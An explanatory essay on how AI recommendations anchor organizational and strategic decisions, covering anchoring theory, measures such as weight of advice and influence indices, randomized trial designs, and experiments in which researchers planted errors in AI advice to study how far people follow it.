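# How AI recommendations anchor strategic choices in organizations, and how the effect is measured

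## The basic ideas of anchoring, advice and strategic choice

Many organizations now consult an AI system before they decide on a plan, an investment or a list of priorities. Software that gives this advice, whether a pricing tool or a general chatbot, is a decision-support system. Its recommendation is a figure, ranking or proposed action shown to a person who makes the final decision. Researchers study how much these recommendations change what organizations consider and choose, and whether the changes are for the better.

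A budget round shows why it is hard to tell how much an AI recommendation influenced a decision. Suppose a planning team has forty project proposals and money for ten. On the first morning, someone asks a chatbot to rank the proposals and shows the team the result. After three weeks of debate, the team funds eight of the chatbot's top ten and two projects ranked lower. The team might have picked those eight anyway. The ranking might also have been better than the team's own judgment, in which case the team was right to rely on it. Or the team might have given the ranking too much weight because they saw it before anyone had formed a view. If competitors put similar proposals to a similar chatbot in the same month, the industry may also end up funding much the same projects, whatever the quality of the advice.

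### The anchoring effect

A famous experiment suggests that the first number people see pulls their later estimates toward it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. The wheel was numbered from 0 to 100 but rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

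A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so the right response was to ignore it, and the whole gap of 20 points counts as error. In the strict sense, the anchoring effect is the pull of a number or option seen first on a later judgment, beyond what its information value justifies. Some psychologists use the term more loosely. *Anchoring* (Strack, Bahnik and Mussweiler, 2016) applies it to any shift of a judgment toward a value that the person considered earlier, justified or not. The two definitions agree for a wheel but differ for an AI system, whose recommendations can carry information, and much of the later disagreement follows from this difference.

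Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move away from it in the right direction, and stop too early. They illustrated this with school students who had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result. A planning team would make the same mistake if it moved a project that a chatbot had ranked fourth down to seventh, when it would have ranked the project twentieth without seeing the chatbot's ranking.

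In *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) offered a rival explanation based on memory, which they called selective accessibility. They argued that comparing something with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and that these facts are still easy to recall when the person makes the final estimate. On this account, a team that begins by asking whether a project deserves fourth place will recall its strengths, and will then judge it with those strengths fresh in mind. The two explanations suggest different remedies. More time should help if people merely stop adjusting too soon, but it may not if they are working from a one-sided set of facts. In that case, they would do better to look deliberately for reasons against the anchor.

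Both accounts face contrary evidence. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues formalized the adjustment account and tested its prediction that people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. They found no such effect across four studies with 898 participants. They concluded that researchers should discard this version of the model, though they still expect some other adjustment model to succeed. Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had failed to replicate a key result for selective accessibility. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* describes a compromise view, which it traces to earlier work. On this view, people adjust from anchors they thought of themselves, whereas anchors from outside act more through selective recall, and both processes may contribute. An AI ranking comes from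 outside, so it would act more through selective recall, but the evidence is too unsettled to rely on this.

The evidence that anchors move judgments is much stronger than the evidence about why they do. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 effect sizes and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stayed large after they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The effect was smaller or even absent when the anchor was a random number, so the best-known demonstration of anchoring, the wheel, shows a kind that is weak on average. The anchors with the strongest effects seem to be those that a reasonable person might take as a hint. An AI recommendation is certainly one of those, so we should expect it to have a strong effect, but it is also harder to call that effect a mistake when the recommendation might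 reasonably be taken as a hint.

### Why an AI recommendation is not a wheel

Suppose a manager expects a project to earn $4 million and an AI system forecasts $6 million. If the two forecasts are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best combined forecast is $5 million, so the manager should move halfway. The manager should move further toward the system's forecast if the system has the better record, and less far if it has the worse one.

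Now suppose that the manager moves from $4 million to $5.8 million. The first $1 million of that movement is sensible, and only the remaining $0.8 million is an anchoring effect in the strict sense. An observer sees only the total movement of $1.8 million. To separate the two parts, the observer has to know how accurate both forecasts are, and in a budget round hardly anyone knows that. The usual measures can't separate them on their own. The weight of advice measures how far people moved toward the advice, and the anchoring index measures how far apart a high and a low anchor push their answers, but neither measures how far people should have moved.

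### The dispute over "anchoring bias"

Much writing on AI and decisions nonetheless describes following a system's advice as "anchoring bias". In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, the behavioural economist Jason Collins (2025) argues that this label is usually wrong by critiquing one paper in detail, by Rastogi and colleagues (2022).

Rastogi and colleagues showed online workers a simple statistical model's predictions and asked them to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. They told the workers that the model was 85 percent accurate and chose practice examples on which it was. On the real test data, its accuracy was about 66 percent, which the researchers lowered to 58 percent by reversing eight of its predictions. Workers often went along with the reversed predictions, though less often when they had 25 seconds to decide than when they had 10. In a second experiment,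 which used a deliberately weakened model, people who worked alone did better than people with AI help on the cases where the model was wrong. The researchers took this as evidence that anchoring bias harms decisions.

Collins replies that these workers behaved sensibly given the information they had. The experimenters had vouched for the model, and fifteen practice rounds had supported that endorsement. When the model was right, workers with AI help did markedly better than those without, and nobody could have kept that benefit while ignoring the model only when it was wrong. He also points out that the first experiment recorded only whether a worker disagreed with the model. It therefore could not distinguish workers who started from the model's answer and adjusted too little from workers who deferred to the model unless they had a clear reason not to. Only the first behavior is anchoring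 in Tversky and Kahneman's sense.

He goes further and argues that people follow AI too little more often than too much. In data from an earlier forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who could change ten of a model's forecasts were less accurate than the model alone. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The forecasting data support his claim. The meta-analysis supports it less clearly, because overriding good advice and accepting bad advice can both produce this result, and the average does not separate them.

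The best evidence for keeping the term "anchoring" comes from studies of useless advice. *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, reports four experiments in which participants were told that the advice was useless. They still moved toward it, even after the researchers had allowed for any intentional use of it. Collins's defence does not apply here because nobody had vouched for the advice, and the remaining effect looks very like that of the wheel.

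These findings conflict less than the debate suggests. A person who moves a third of the way toward any advice will use excellent advice too little and worthless advice too much. A researcher will therefore report neglect if the experiment supplied excellent advice and anchoring if it supplied worthless advice. In both cases, the person fails to distinguish good advice from bad. *Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) similarly describes the ability to tell credible advice from arbitrary anchors as a major part of rational advice taking.

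People seldom know how reliable an AI system is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the way the advice comes about), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States a series of 160 photographs of faces. Participants stated how likely it was that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. About half of them received no information on the system's accuracy. For them, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, does not give a unique correct answer, because how far to move depends on what they assume about the system, and many assumptions are defensible.

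Researchers can learn something from the pattern of people's responses to recommendations even when they cannot say what the right response was. Across 60,252 pairs of beliefs, participants moved toward the recommendation by 7 percentage points on average. They moved most when it contradicted an opinion they were nearly certain of, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. The usual variants of Bayes' rule, by contrast, predict that the firmest beliefs move least when contradicted. In another setting, radiologists gave AI advice less weight than its information warranted, according to work by Agarwal and colleagues that Kovach and colleagues cite.

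Under the strict definition, people who follow an AI recommendation are anchored by it only if they move further toward it than its quality, as far as they can reasonably judge it, justifies. A researcher has to show this before calling the effect anchoring.

### What a recommendation can change

The budget ranking can affect a single estimate or choice. For example, the team might raise its forecast for one project because the chatbot's figure was higher, or fund a project it would otherwise have turned down. Nearly all the classic experiments test for this kind of effect, since a researcher can ask for a number before and after the advice and compare the two.

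An AI recommendation can also affect the option set, the alternatives that the organization considers. A team short of time may discuss the first fifteen projects on the list and never reach the other twenty-five. It may not ask whether some of the money should go to an idea that no department had proposed. The team could then judge every project on its shortlist well but have already excluded the best option. Comparing estimates before and after the advice would not detect this, because nobody makes an estimate for an option that never comes up.

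The last effect is on how much choices vary across firms, which no single firm can observe from its own decisions. If many firms consult the same or very similar models, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, their budgets may become more alike. This can happen without anchoring, because each firm might give the advice exactly the weight it deserves, profit from it, and still choose the same projects as its rivals. Anchoring can also occur without convergence, as when a hundred teams each rely too heavily on a different, unrelated ranking. Researchers therefore cannot infer that an industry is converging from evidence that individuals over-follow AI, or that anyone has made a mistake from similar choices across firms.

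### What makes a choice strategic

A choice is strategic when an organization makes it rarely, can reverse it only at great cost, and learns the result late, when it is hard to separate from other influences such as the state of the economy or the skill of the people who carried it out. A hotel's decision to build a second hotel in another country is an example. Setting room prices with an AI tool doesn't fit this definition, because the hotel makes thousands of similar decisions a month, learns within days whether the rooms sold, and can change the price the next day.

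Each of these features makes the anchoring effect hard to detect. Suppose relying on flawed recommendations cuts an investment's chance of success from 60 to 50 percent, which would be a serious loss. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need nearly 400 investments made with the recommendations and as many made without them. A firm that makes twelve such investments a year would take more than sixty years to supply that many. Pooling data from many firms provides a larger sample, but firms that consult AI differ from firms that do not, and so do their investments.

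A company also learns how the projects it funded turned out but almost never learns how the rejected ones would have done, so its records don't show when a recommendation led it to reject a good project. Planning teams usually don't write down their views before they see the ranking, so there is no baseline for measuring how much it changed them. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, observes that the benefits of AI applications in general are harder to show when the purpose is winning markets than when it is efficiency, and harder still when it is the search for new knowledge. Strategic uses tend to be among the harder cases. Much of the available evidence therefore comes from quick, repeated tasks, and how well it applies to strategy is debatable.

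### How much organizations use AI for decisions

The most reliable figures come from the usage records of the companies that sell the software. These companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but their records do not depend on anyone's memory. *AI in the Enterprise*, by Counts, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), analyzes a random sample of 105,000 conversations with M365 Copilot Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's office software, from one week in February 2026. A language model sorted the conversations using the US Department of Labor's catalogue of work activities. "Getting Information" and "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" together accounted for more than a quarter of what users were trying to do, compared with 6 percent of work across the labor market. The second category is broad, however, and much of it must be ordinary troubleshooting. When the researchers instead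 sorted users' prompts by intent, summarizing, meetings, and ideation and planning together accounted for only about 7 percent.

In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues used OpenAI's records to study ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy for their staff. All of them were employees or paid contractors of OpenAI. The volume of text the product generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly fourfold among firms that had already adopted it by the start of that period. Six months after adoption, managers and directors made up about 24 percent of weekly users at the average firm, and executives about 10 percent. Executives sent fewer messages than their colleagues, but a larger share of them used it for overviews of a topic, facts and figures, and legal or financial questions. Planning was among the twelve tasks with the most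 users. So people who make strategic choices do consult these systems on matters that feed into those choices. The data do not show how the answers were used or what workers went on to produce, and they do not cover use of other companies' products or of personal accounts.

Surveys can in principle cover all of that, but their results depend heavily on wording. Castellacci cites a case in which 7 percent of US firms reported using AI when asked about producing goods or services, and 17 percent when asked about any business function. He also found that only four of 44 recent firm-level studies recorded what the AI was used for.

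In *Study Finds That Execs Are Already Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI*, an article for the website Futurism, Wilkins reports more dramatic figures from a poll of 200 British business leaders by the market research agency 3Gem, but does not say who paid for it. Of those polled, 62 percent said they used AI for "most decisions", 46 percent said they relied on its advice more than on their colleagues' advice, and 70 percent said they second-guessed their own ideas when AI disagreed. The usage records do not support a claim as broad as "most decisions", though they do not measure quite the same thing. The last answer is the closest to anchoring, but it is also the one for which self-report is weakest. Leaders can report that they had second thoughts, but they cannot observe what they would have chosen without the recommendation, and they may have been right to reconsider.

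## How the pull of a recommendation is measured

Researchers have two ways to estimate what people would have chosen without a recommendation. They can ask for a judgment before the recommendation appears, or compare people who saw one recommendation with similar people who saw a different one or none.

### Numerical judgments

Suppose a manager forecasts that a new product will sell 100,000 units. An AI system then forecasts 160,000, and the manager settles on a plan for 136,000. The usual measure of the manager's movement is the weight of advice:

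weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Here the weight is 36,000 / 60,000, or 0.6. It would be 0 if the manager had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its figure. It can also fall outside this range, and would be −0.17 if she had reacted to the AI's optimistic figure by cutting the plan to 90,000. Some researchers use the absolute size of both differences. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists this version among the standard measures. It turns −0.17 into 0.17, so a move away from the advice looks like a move toward it.

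The formula also fails when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the two are equal, it divides by zero. If the AI had forecast 101,000 and the manager had moved to 105,000 for an unrelated reason, the weight would be 5. Researchers can drop cases where the gap is very small and cut off weights below 0 and above 1, but both remedies discard information. In the dropped cases, the AI confirmed what the person already thought, and that can matter too, for example by making a manager confident enough to stop looking for problems.

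Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose replacing the ratio with a regression, which estimates the weight from many judgments at once. A conference poster by Rebholz (2023) gives the equation:

final = w × advice + (1 − w) × first + error

The weight w can differ between people and between tasks, so researchers can test whether, for example, experts give advice less weight than laypeople do. Cases where the advice equals the first estimate are no longer a problem. In its simplest form, however, the regression averages the individual weights, counting each case in proportion to the square of the gap between the advice and the first estimate. A case with a gap of 60,000 units therefore counts 3,600 times as much as one with a gap of 1,000, and a few large disagreements can dominate the result.

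People treat advice that is far from their own estimate differently from advice that is close to it. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reviews earlier studies in which people gave advice less weight the further it lay from their own estimate. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) separates whether people use advice at all from how far they move toward it. A larger gap made people more likely to use the advice but reduced the share of the gap that they covered. The manager's weight of 0.6 therefore depends partly on the AI's forecast, and might have been 0.4 if the forecast had been 300,000.

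The anchoring index does without a first judgment. It compares people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, the median answers were 45 and 25 and the anchors were 65 and 10, so the anchoring index is 20 / 55, or 0.36. The index is closely related to the weight of advice. If people's answers are a weighted average of the anchor and what they would have said anyway, with weight w on the anchor, then raising the anchor by one point raises the answer by w points, and the index is roughly the average weight. Schreiner (2024) notes in *Time for an update* that the same idea of measuring outside influence covers both unrelated anchors and algorithmic output. On this scale, the participants gave a random number a weight of about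 0.36, and the manager gave the AI's forecast a weight of 0.6.

### Yes-or-no choices

Many strategic choices are not numerical, such as whether a committee funds or rejects a project. The simplest measure for these choices is adherence, which is how often the committee's decisions match the AI's recommendations. Adherence cannot show influence on its own, because the committee may have already agreed with the AI before seeing its recommendations.

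A better approach is to run the AI on every project but show its recommendation for only some of them, chosen at random. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call running the AI without showing its output "silent deployment". Suppose committees match the AI on 85 percent of the projects where they see its recommendation and on 70 percent of those where they do not. Showing the recommendation then raises agreement by 15 percentage points. Without seeing it, committees would have disagreed with the AI on 30 percent of projects. The recommendation therefore changes the decision in about half of those cases, provided that seeing it never turns a committee against it. Someone who knew only the 85 percent figure would probably guess a much larger effect.

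Researchers can count changes of mind directly if they record people's decisions before showing them the AI's advice. Campagner and colleagues calculate an influence index by subtracting people's agreement with the AI before they saw its advice from their agreement afterwards. They applied it to four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81 percent, but the index never exceeded 0.27.

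If researchers know the right answers, they can also measure whether people were right to follow the AI or to keep their own answers. Relative AI reliance is the share of initial mistakes that people corrected when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that they kept when the AI was wrong. Suppose an analyst corrects 24 of 40 mistakes after good advice and keeps 8 of 20 right answers after bad advice, for scores of 0.6 and 0.4. This analyst followed the AI in 60 percent of disagreements whether it was right or wrong, and so showed no ability to tell good advice from bad.

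Campagner and colleagues also distinguish automation bias, which is giving up a right answer for wrong advice, from self-anchoring, which is keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Among clinicians reading MRI scans, the odds of keeping a wrong first answer against correct advice were about seven times the odds of giving it up. A person's own first opinion can thus act as an anchor and make AI advice less useful. Medical researchers can measure this because they usually have a confirmed diagnosis to compare answers with, whereas a strategic choice rarely has a known right answer.

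### How much weight the advice deserves

In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive how far a person should move toward advice. They assume that neither forecast is systematically too high or too low and that the errors of the two are unrelated. For the sales forecast, the weight that makes the final plan most accurate is then:

best weight = manager's error variance / (manager's error variance + AI's error variance)

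The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error. The table applies the formula to the manager who gave the AI a weight of 0.6, first with an AI as accurate as the manager and then with one whose typical error is half the manager's.

| | AI as accurate as the manager | AI with half the manager's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's typical error | 30,000 | 30,000 |
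| AI's typical error | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Best weight on the AI | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Best plan | 130,000 | 148,000 |
| Manager's plan, at weight 0.6 | 136,000 | 136,000 |
| Typical error at the best weight | 21,200 | 13,400 |
| Typical error at weight 0.6 | 21,600 | 15,000 |

In both cases, the manager moved 36,000 units toward the AI's forecast. That was 6,000 units more than the forecast justified when the AI was as accurate as the manager, and 12,000 units less than it justified when the AI was more accurate. A study that reports only a weight of 0.6 therefore measures the AI's influence but not bias, meaning whether the manager relied on the AI too much or too little.

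Relying slightly too much on the equally accurate AI adds only about 400 units to the typical error, while relying too little on the more accurate one adds 1,600. In the second case, the manager's work on the forecast makes the plan no more accurate than the AI's forecast alone.

A manager can also give the AI's forecast the wrong weight because they misjudge its accuracy. A manager who thinks the AI's error variance is two-thirds of their own, when it is really a quarter, will calculate a best weight of 0.6 and apply it exactly. Telling this manager to resist anchoring would make the weight worse, but showing them the AI's track record might help. Bednarik and Schultze found that, over a wide range of such misjudgments, weighting by perceived accuracy still beats both simple averaging and picking the forecast that seems better. Averaging is safer when the two forecasters are about equally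 good and the person judges the difference badly.

The best weight also depends on whether the manager's and the AI's errors are correlated and whether the AI's forecasts are systematically off. A manager and an AI that draw on the same market reports tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the more accurate AI rises from 0.8 to 1, because the manager's forecast no longer adds anything useful. If the errors were unrelated but the AI's forecasts also ran 30,000 units too high on average, and the manager did not know to correct for it, the best weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.44.

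Recent forecasting contests suggest that giving AI advice a high weight can be correct. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. As a team, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result against superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

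These scores are not error variances, so they do not give an exact weight. But if an AI forecasts about as well as a professional and their errors are unrelated, the professional should give the AI's forecast a weight of about 0.5, and someone who forecasts less well should give it more. Fu and Hanaki cite a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, which found that people on average give advice substantially less than equal weight. The best weight also rises as AI systems improve, so a weight that was over-reliance in early 2025 could be under-reliance now.

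This does not apply to every AI system or every forecast. A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's contest trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The questions also concerned events that outsiders could research, whereas a sales manager may know that a large customer is about to leave. To find out how much weight its own AI deserves, a company has to keep its managers' first forecasts and the AI's forecasts and compare both with what happened. It can do this for quarterly sales, but hardly for a decision it makes once a decade.

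### Comparing experimental designs

**Recording a first judgment.** Fu and Hanaki asked 87 students in Osaka to estimate what share of each of 30 news articles a human had written. The students then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or from another student and gave a second answer. This design gives a weight for the advice for almost every person and article. But people who have just committed to a number may want to defend it, so the measured pull may be weaker than in ordinary work, where a planning team might see a chatbot's ranking before giving any answer of its own.

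Withholding the recommendation at random avoids the problem of commitment and shows how access to the AI affects decisions and results. But it gives only an average effect, which can mislead. If the AI's forecasts are higher than the managers' for half the products and lower for the other half, the average plan may not change even though every plan moved. Researchers should therefore compare how close the plans come to the AI's forecasts when managers see them and when the forecasts are hidden.

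Withholding AI advice is also becoming harder, since people without access to the company's system can ask their own chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models this situation. In the model, a person who trusts the company's system as much as their own judgment gives it a weight of one half. If they also consult a chatbot they trust equally, the weight on the company's system drops to one third, although they trust it as much as before. A researcher who did not know about the chatbot would wrongly conclude that trust had fallen. In the paper's forecasting experiment with 69 people, participants kept only about a third of the weight on their own first judgment when they saw advice from both a company system and a personal AI. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some did not try and others tried but failed, so having access to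 a tool is a poor proxy for having seen its advice.

One way to measure the pull of a recommendation is to randomly vary the figure managers see. Suppose half see a forecast of 155,000 units and half see 165,000, and the second group's average plan is 6,000 units higher. The weight on the forecast is 6,000 divided by 10,000, or 0.6. Managers don't have to state a judgment before seeing the forecast. Because the figures are assigned at random, differences between the managers or their products cannot explain the result. But it does not prove bias, because managers with good reason to trust the AI would also plan for more units when shown a higher forecast.

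A researcher can ethically show false figures in a laboratory and explain afterwards, but a company that gives its managers false forecasts before a real investment is deceiving them and risking other people's money. One way to avoid this is to use the natural variation in the AI's answers. Fu and Hanaki asked GPT-4 the same question 24 times for each article and showed each participant in the AI group one of its answers, chosen at random. However, these answers may be close together, in which case the researcher needs many more participants to detect an effect.

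**Showing the recommendation early or late.** One group sees the AI's advice before forming a view, and another sees it afterwards. Both groups end up with the same information, so its value cannot explain a difference between their final judgments. This design comes closest to testing for anchoring in the strict sense. Fu and Hanaki cite a study by Yin and colleagues in which physicians were most accurate when AI advice came after their own initial diagnosis, less accurate when it came before, and least accurate when they had no AI advice. Without a measure of accuracy, the comparison would have been ambiguous, because the late group may stick to its own first opinion just as the early group sticks to the AI's.

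### When people see many recommendations

Most of these designs treat each decision as separate, but a manager who uses an AI system every week learns when to trust it, stops checking it, or gets tired of it and ignores it. A trial that observes only one use would miss these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such adaptation.

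They propose measuring four effects. Suppose that after six months, analysts who never had the AI make the right call in 70 percent of cases. Analysts who receive it for the first time that month are right in 80 percent, and analysts who have had it all along are right in 74 percent. Analysts who had it for the first five months and then lost it are right in 66 percent. The four effects are then:

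- **Immediate effect:** 80 − 70, a gain of 10 points from first use.
- **Habituation effect:** 74 − 80, a loss of 6 points from repeated use.
- **Global effect:** 74 − 70, a gain of 4 points from having the AI throughout. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- **Skilling effect:** 66 − 70, a loss of 4 points in what analysts can do without the AI after they have become used to it.

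A one-off trial would show the 10-point gain, but a company that bought the system on that evidence would gain only 4 points, and its analysts would become worse at working alone. The loss from repeated use could have occurred because analysts stopped questioning the AI or because they began to ignore it. The measured effects don't distinguish between these causes, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews.

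In trials, researchers often decide at random for each case whether the person sees the recommendation. This gives people only partial exposure to the AI, though it seems efficient because each person supplies cases of both kinds. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, by Raji and Liu (2025), discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw a risk score for arrested people with even case numbers but not for those with odd ones. The judge might have ignored the score to treat everyone consistently, or might have learned its pattern and applied it to the cases without a score. Either way, the trial would not show what happens when a judge sees the score every time.

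Raji and Liu give three models of how an experiment's design can change people's behavior. In the treatment exposure model, judges follow the recommendation more often if they see it in a larger share of their cases. In the capacity constraint model, they follow it less often as it flags more people as high-risk, because they can act on only a limited number of warnings. In the low trust model, they follow it less often after seeing it make mistakes.

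Suppose that in 20 percent of cases an algorithm recommends detaining someone the judge would otherwise release, and that it never recommends releasing someone the judge would otherwise detain. Judges follow 50 percent of these detention recommendations if they see the algorithm's recommendations in half of their cases, and 70 percent if they see them in every case. A trial that shows recommendations in half of each judge's cases would find that they raise detention by 10 percentage points in those cases, but using them in every case would raise it by 14. Under the capacity constraint model, the trial would instead overestimate the effect of using them in every case, because judges who see fewer warnings can act on a larger share of them.

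Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate several judges. Changing how the cases with scores were spread across judges altered the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation relies on assumptions about how judges behave, so it shows that such an error is possible but not that it occurred in the original study. The original researchers had tested whether the score in one case affected decisions in others and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test only reshuffled the order of cases. This left the overall share of cases with a score unchanged, so the test could not detect an effect of that share.

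Researchers can randomize recommendations at two levels. They first randomly assign each person a share of cases that will come with recommendations, from none to all, and then randomly choose which of that person's cases these are. Comparing people with different shares shows whether exposure to recommendations changes behavior. The comparison requires many decision-makers, because a difference between only two might reflect who they are.

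Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design for measuring all four of their effects. Some people have the AI throughout, some never have it, some gain it at staggered times, and some lose it at staggered times. A trial of twelve monthly decisions has 24 such schedules, so it needs at least 24 people, but reliable results take far more. In one set of simulations, people agreed with the AI more often as they got used to it. When full exposure raised agreement by 20 percentage points, the design needed about 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization. When full exposure raised agreement by 10 points, it needed about 833.

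Few companies have that many people making comparable strategic decisions. A smaller company may do better to give some people the AI throughout and others no access. This design estimates the global effect more efficiently but cannot separate the effect of first use from the effect of habit. If colleagues discuss the AI's advice with each other, the company would have to assign whole departments or sites rather than individuals, which would shrink the effective sample further.

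Chatbots raise a problem that none of these designs solves. The double wedge assumes an algorithm that stays the same throughout the trial and gives a single recommended action. A language model writes long answers that depend on how the user asks, and it may adapt to that user over time. If a manager relies on it more after a year, the manager may have changed, or the advice may now suit the manager better. Wang and Baiocchi leave separating these two explanations to future work.

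## Laboratory and online experiments on following AI advice

Most controlled experiments on AI advice use puzzles, medical images, school grades or small investments instead of strategic choices. The stakes are lower than in a real strategic decision, but the researchers know the right answer, so they can give people good advice in some cases and bad advice in others. They can then measure how well people tell the two apart.

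### Planted errors in predictions and puzzles

The experiments on students' results that Collins criticized are an early example. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) first tested whether extra time helps people notice that AI advice is wrong. Each of 47 online workers had 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student in different parts of the task. The researchers reversed the model's prediction in eight cases, and workers disagreed with these reversed predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. Disagreement rose by an estimated one percentage point or so per second, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, which barely excludes zero. Collins adds that the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. He also suspects an error in the published chart, because it shows workers disagreeing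 with the other predictions only about 10 percent of the time.

In the second experiment, 479 workers could see three useful facts about each student that the model lacked. Workers without advice were right 61.9 percent of the time, the model alone about 60 percent, and the four groups that saw the model's predictions between 61 and 61.9 percent. Overall accuracy hardly changed with advice, although the workers got different students right. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, workers without advice were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent in three of the four groups with advice.

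Extra time alone did not help in this experiment. One group had 25 seconds for each low-confidence prediction and was right on 37.5 percent of those the model got wrong. A group with about 18 seconds for every prediction was right on 36.4 percent. Only workers who had the extra time and also saw a label marking low-confidence predictions did clearly better, at 43.8 percent. The label may have made the difference, but no group saw it without the extra time.

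A calculation supports Collins's view that this reliance was sensible. If the student's details and the model's prediction are independent evidence, a worker who believed the researchers' claim that the model was 85 percent accurate should have overruled it only when the details alone made the opposite result more than 85 percent likely. Workers without advice were right only 62 percent of the time, so they can't often have been that sure. The experiments show how much harm a false claim about accuracy can do, but they are weak evidence of anchoring in the strict sense.

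In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a more recent paper from the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave (2026) used a chatbot and a larger sample. They gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first of three studies by Shaw and Nave, 121 people worked on puzzles alone in a laboratory and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People who worked alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half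 of the puzzles, and when they did, they gave its answer 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often give the same wrong answers without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure. That 14-point drop covers all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, including those on which people did not consult it. If the chatbot affected accuracy only when people consulted it, it cut accuracy in those cases by about 27 points.

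The chatbot's right answers also raised accuracy more (by 25 points) than its wrong answers lowered it (by 14). On these figures, access to the chatbot would raise overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time, assuming that people relied on it to the same extent. About half of its answers in the experiment were wrong, yet people with the chatbot still solved more puzzles overall than people without it. "Surrender" is therefore a rather loaded name for a habit that improved results on average. However, participants were poor at noticing the chatbot's errors, and having it raised their confidence to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 among those who worked alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

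### Experts who review an AI's judgment

Experts might be better at spotting bad advice than online workers and students. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated again with help from a working AI system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With its help, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with a 10-second countdown.

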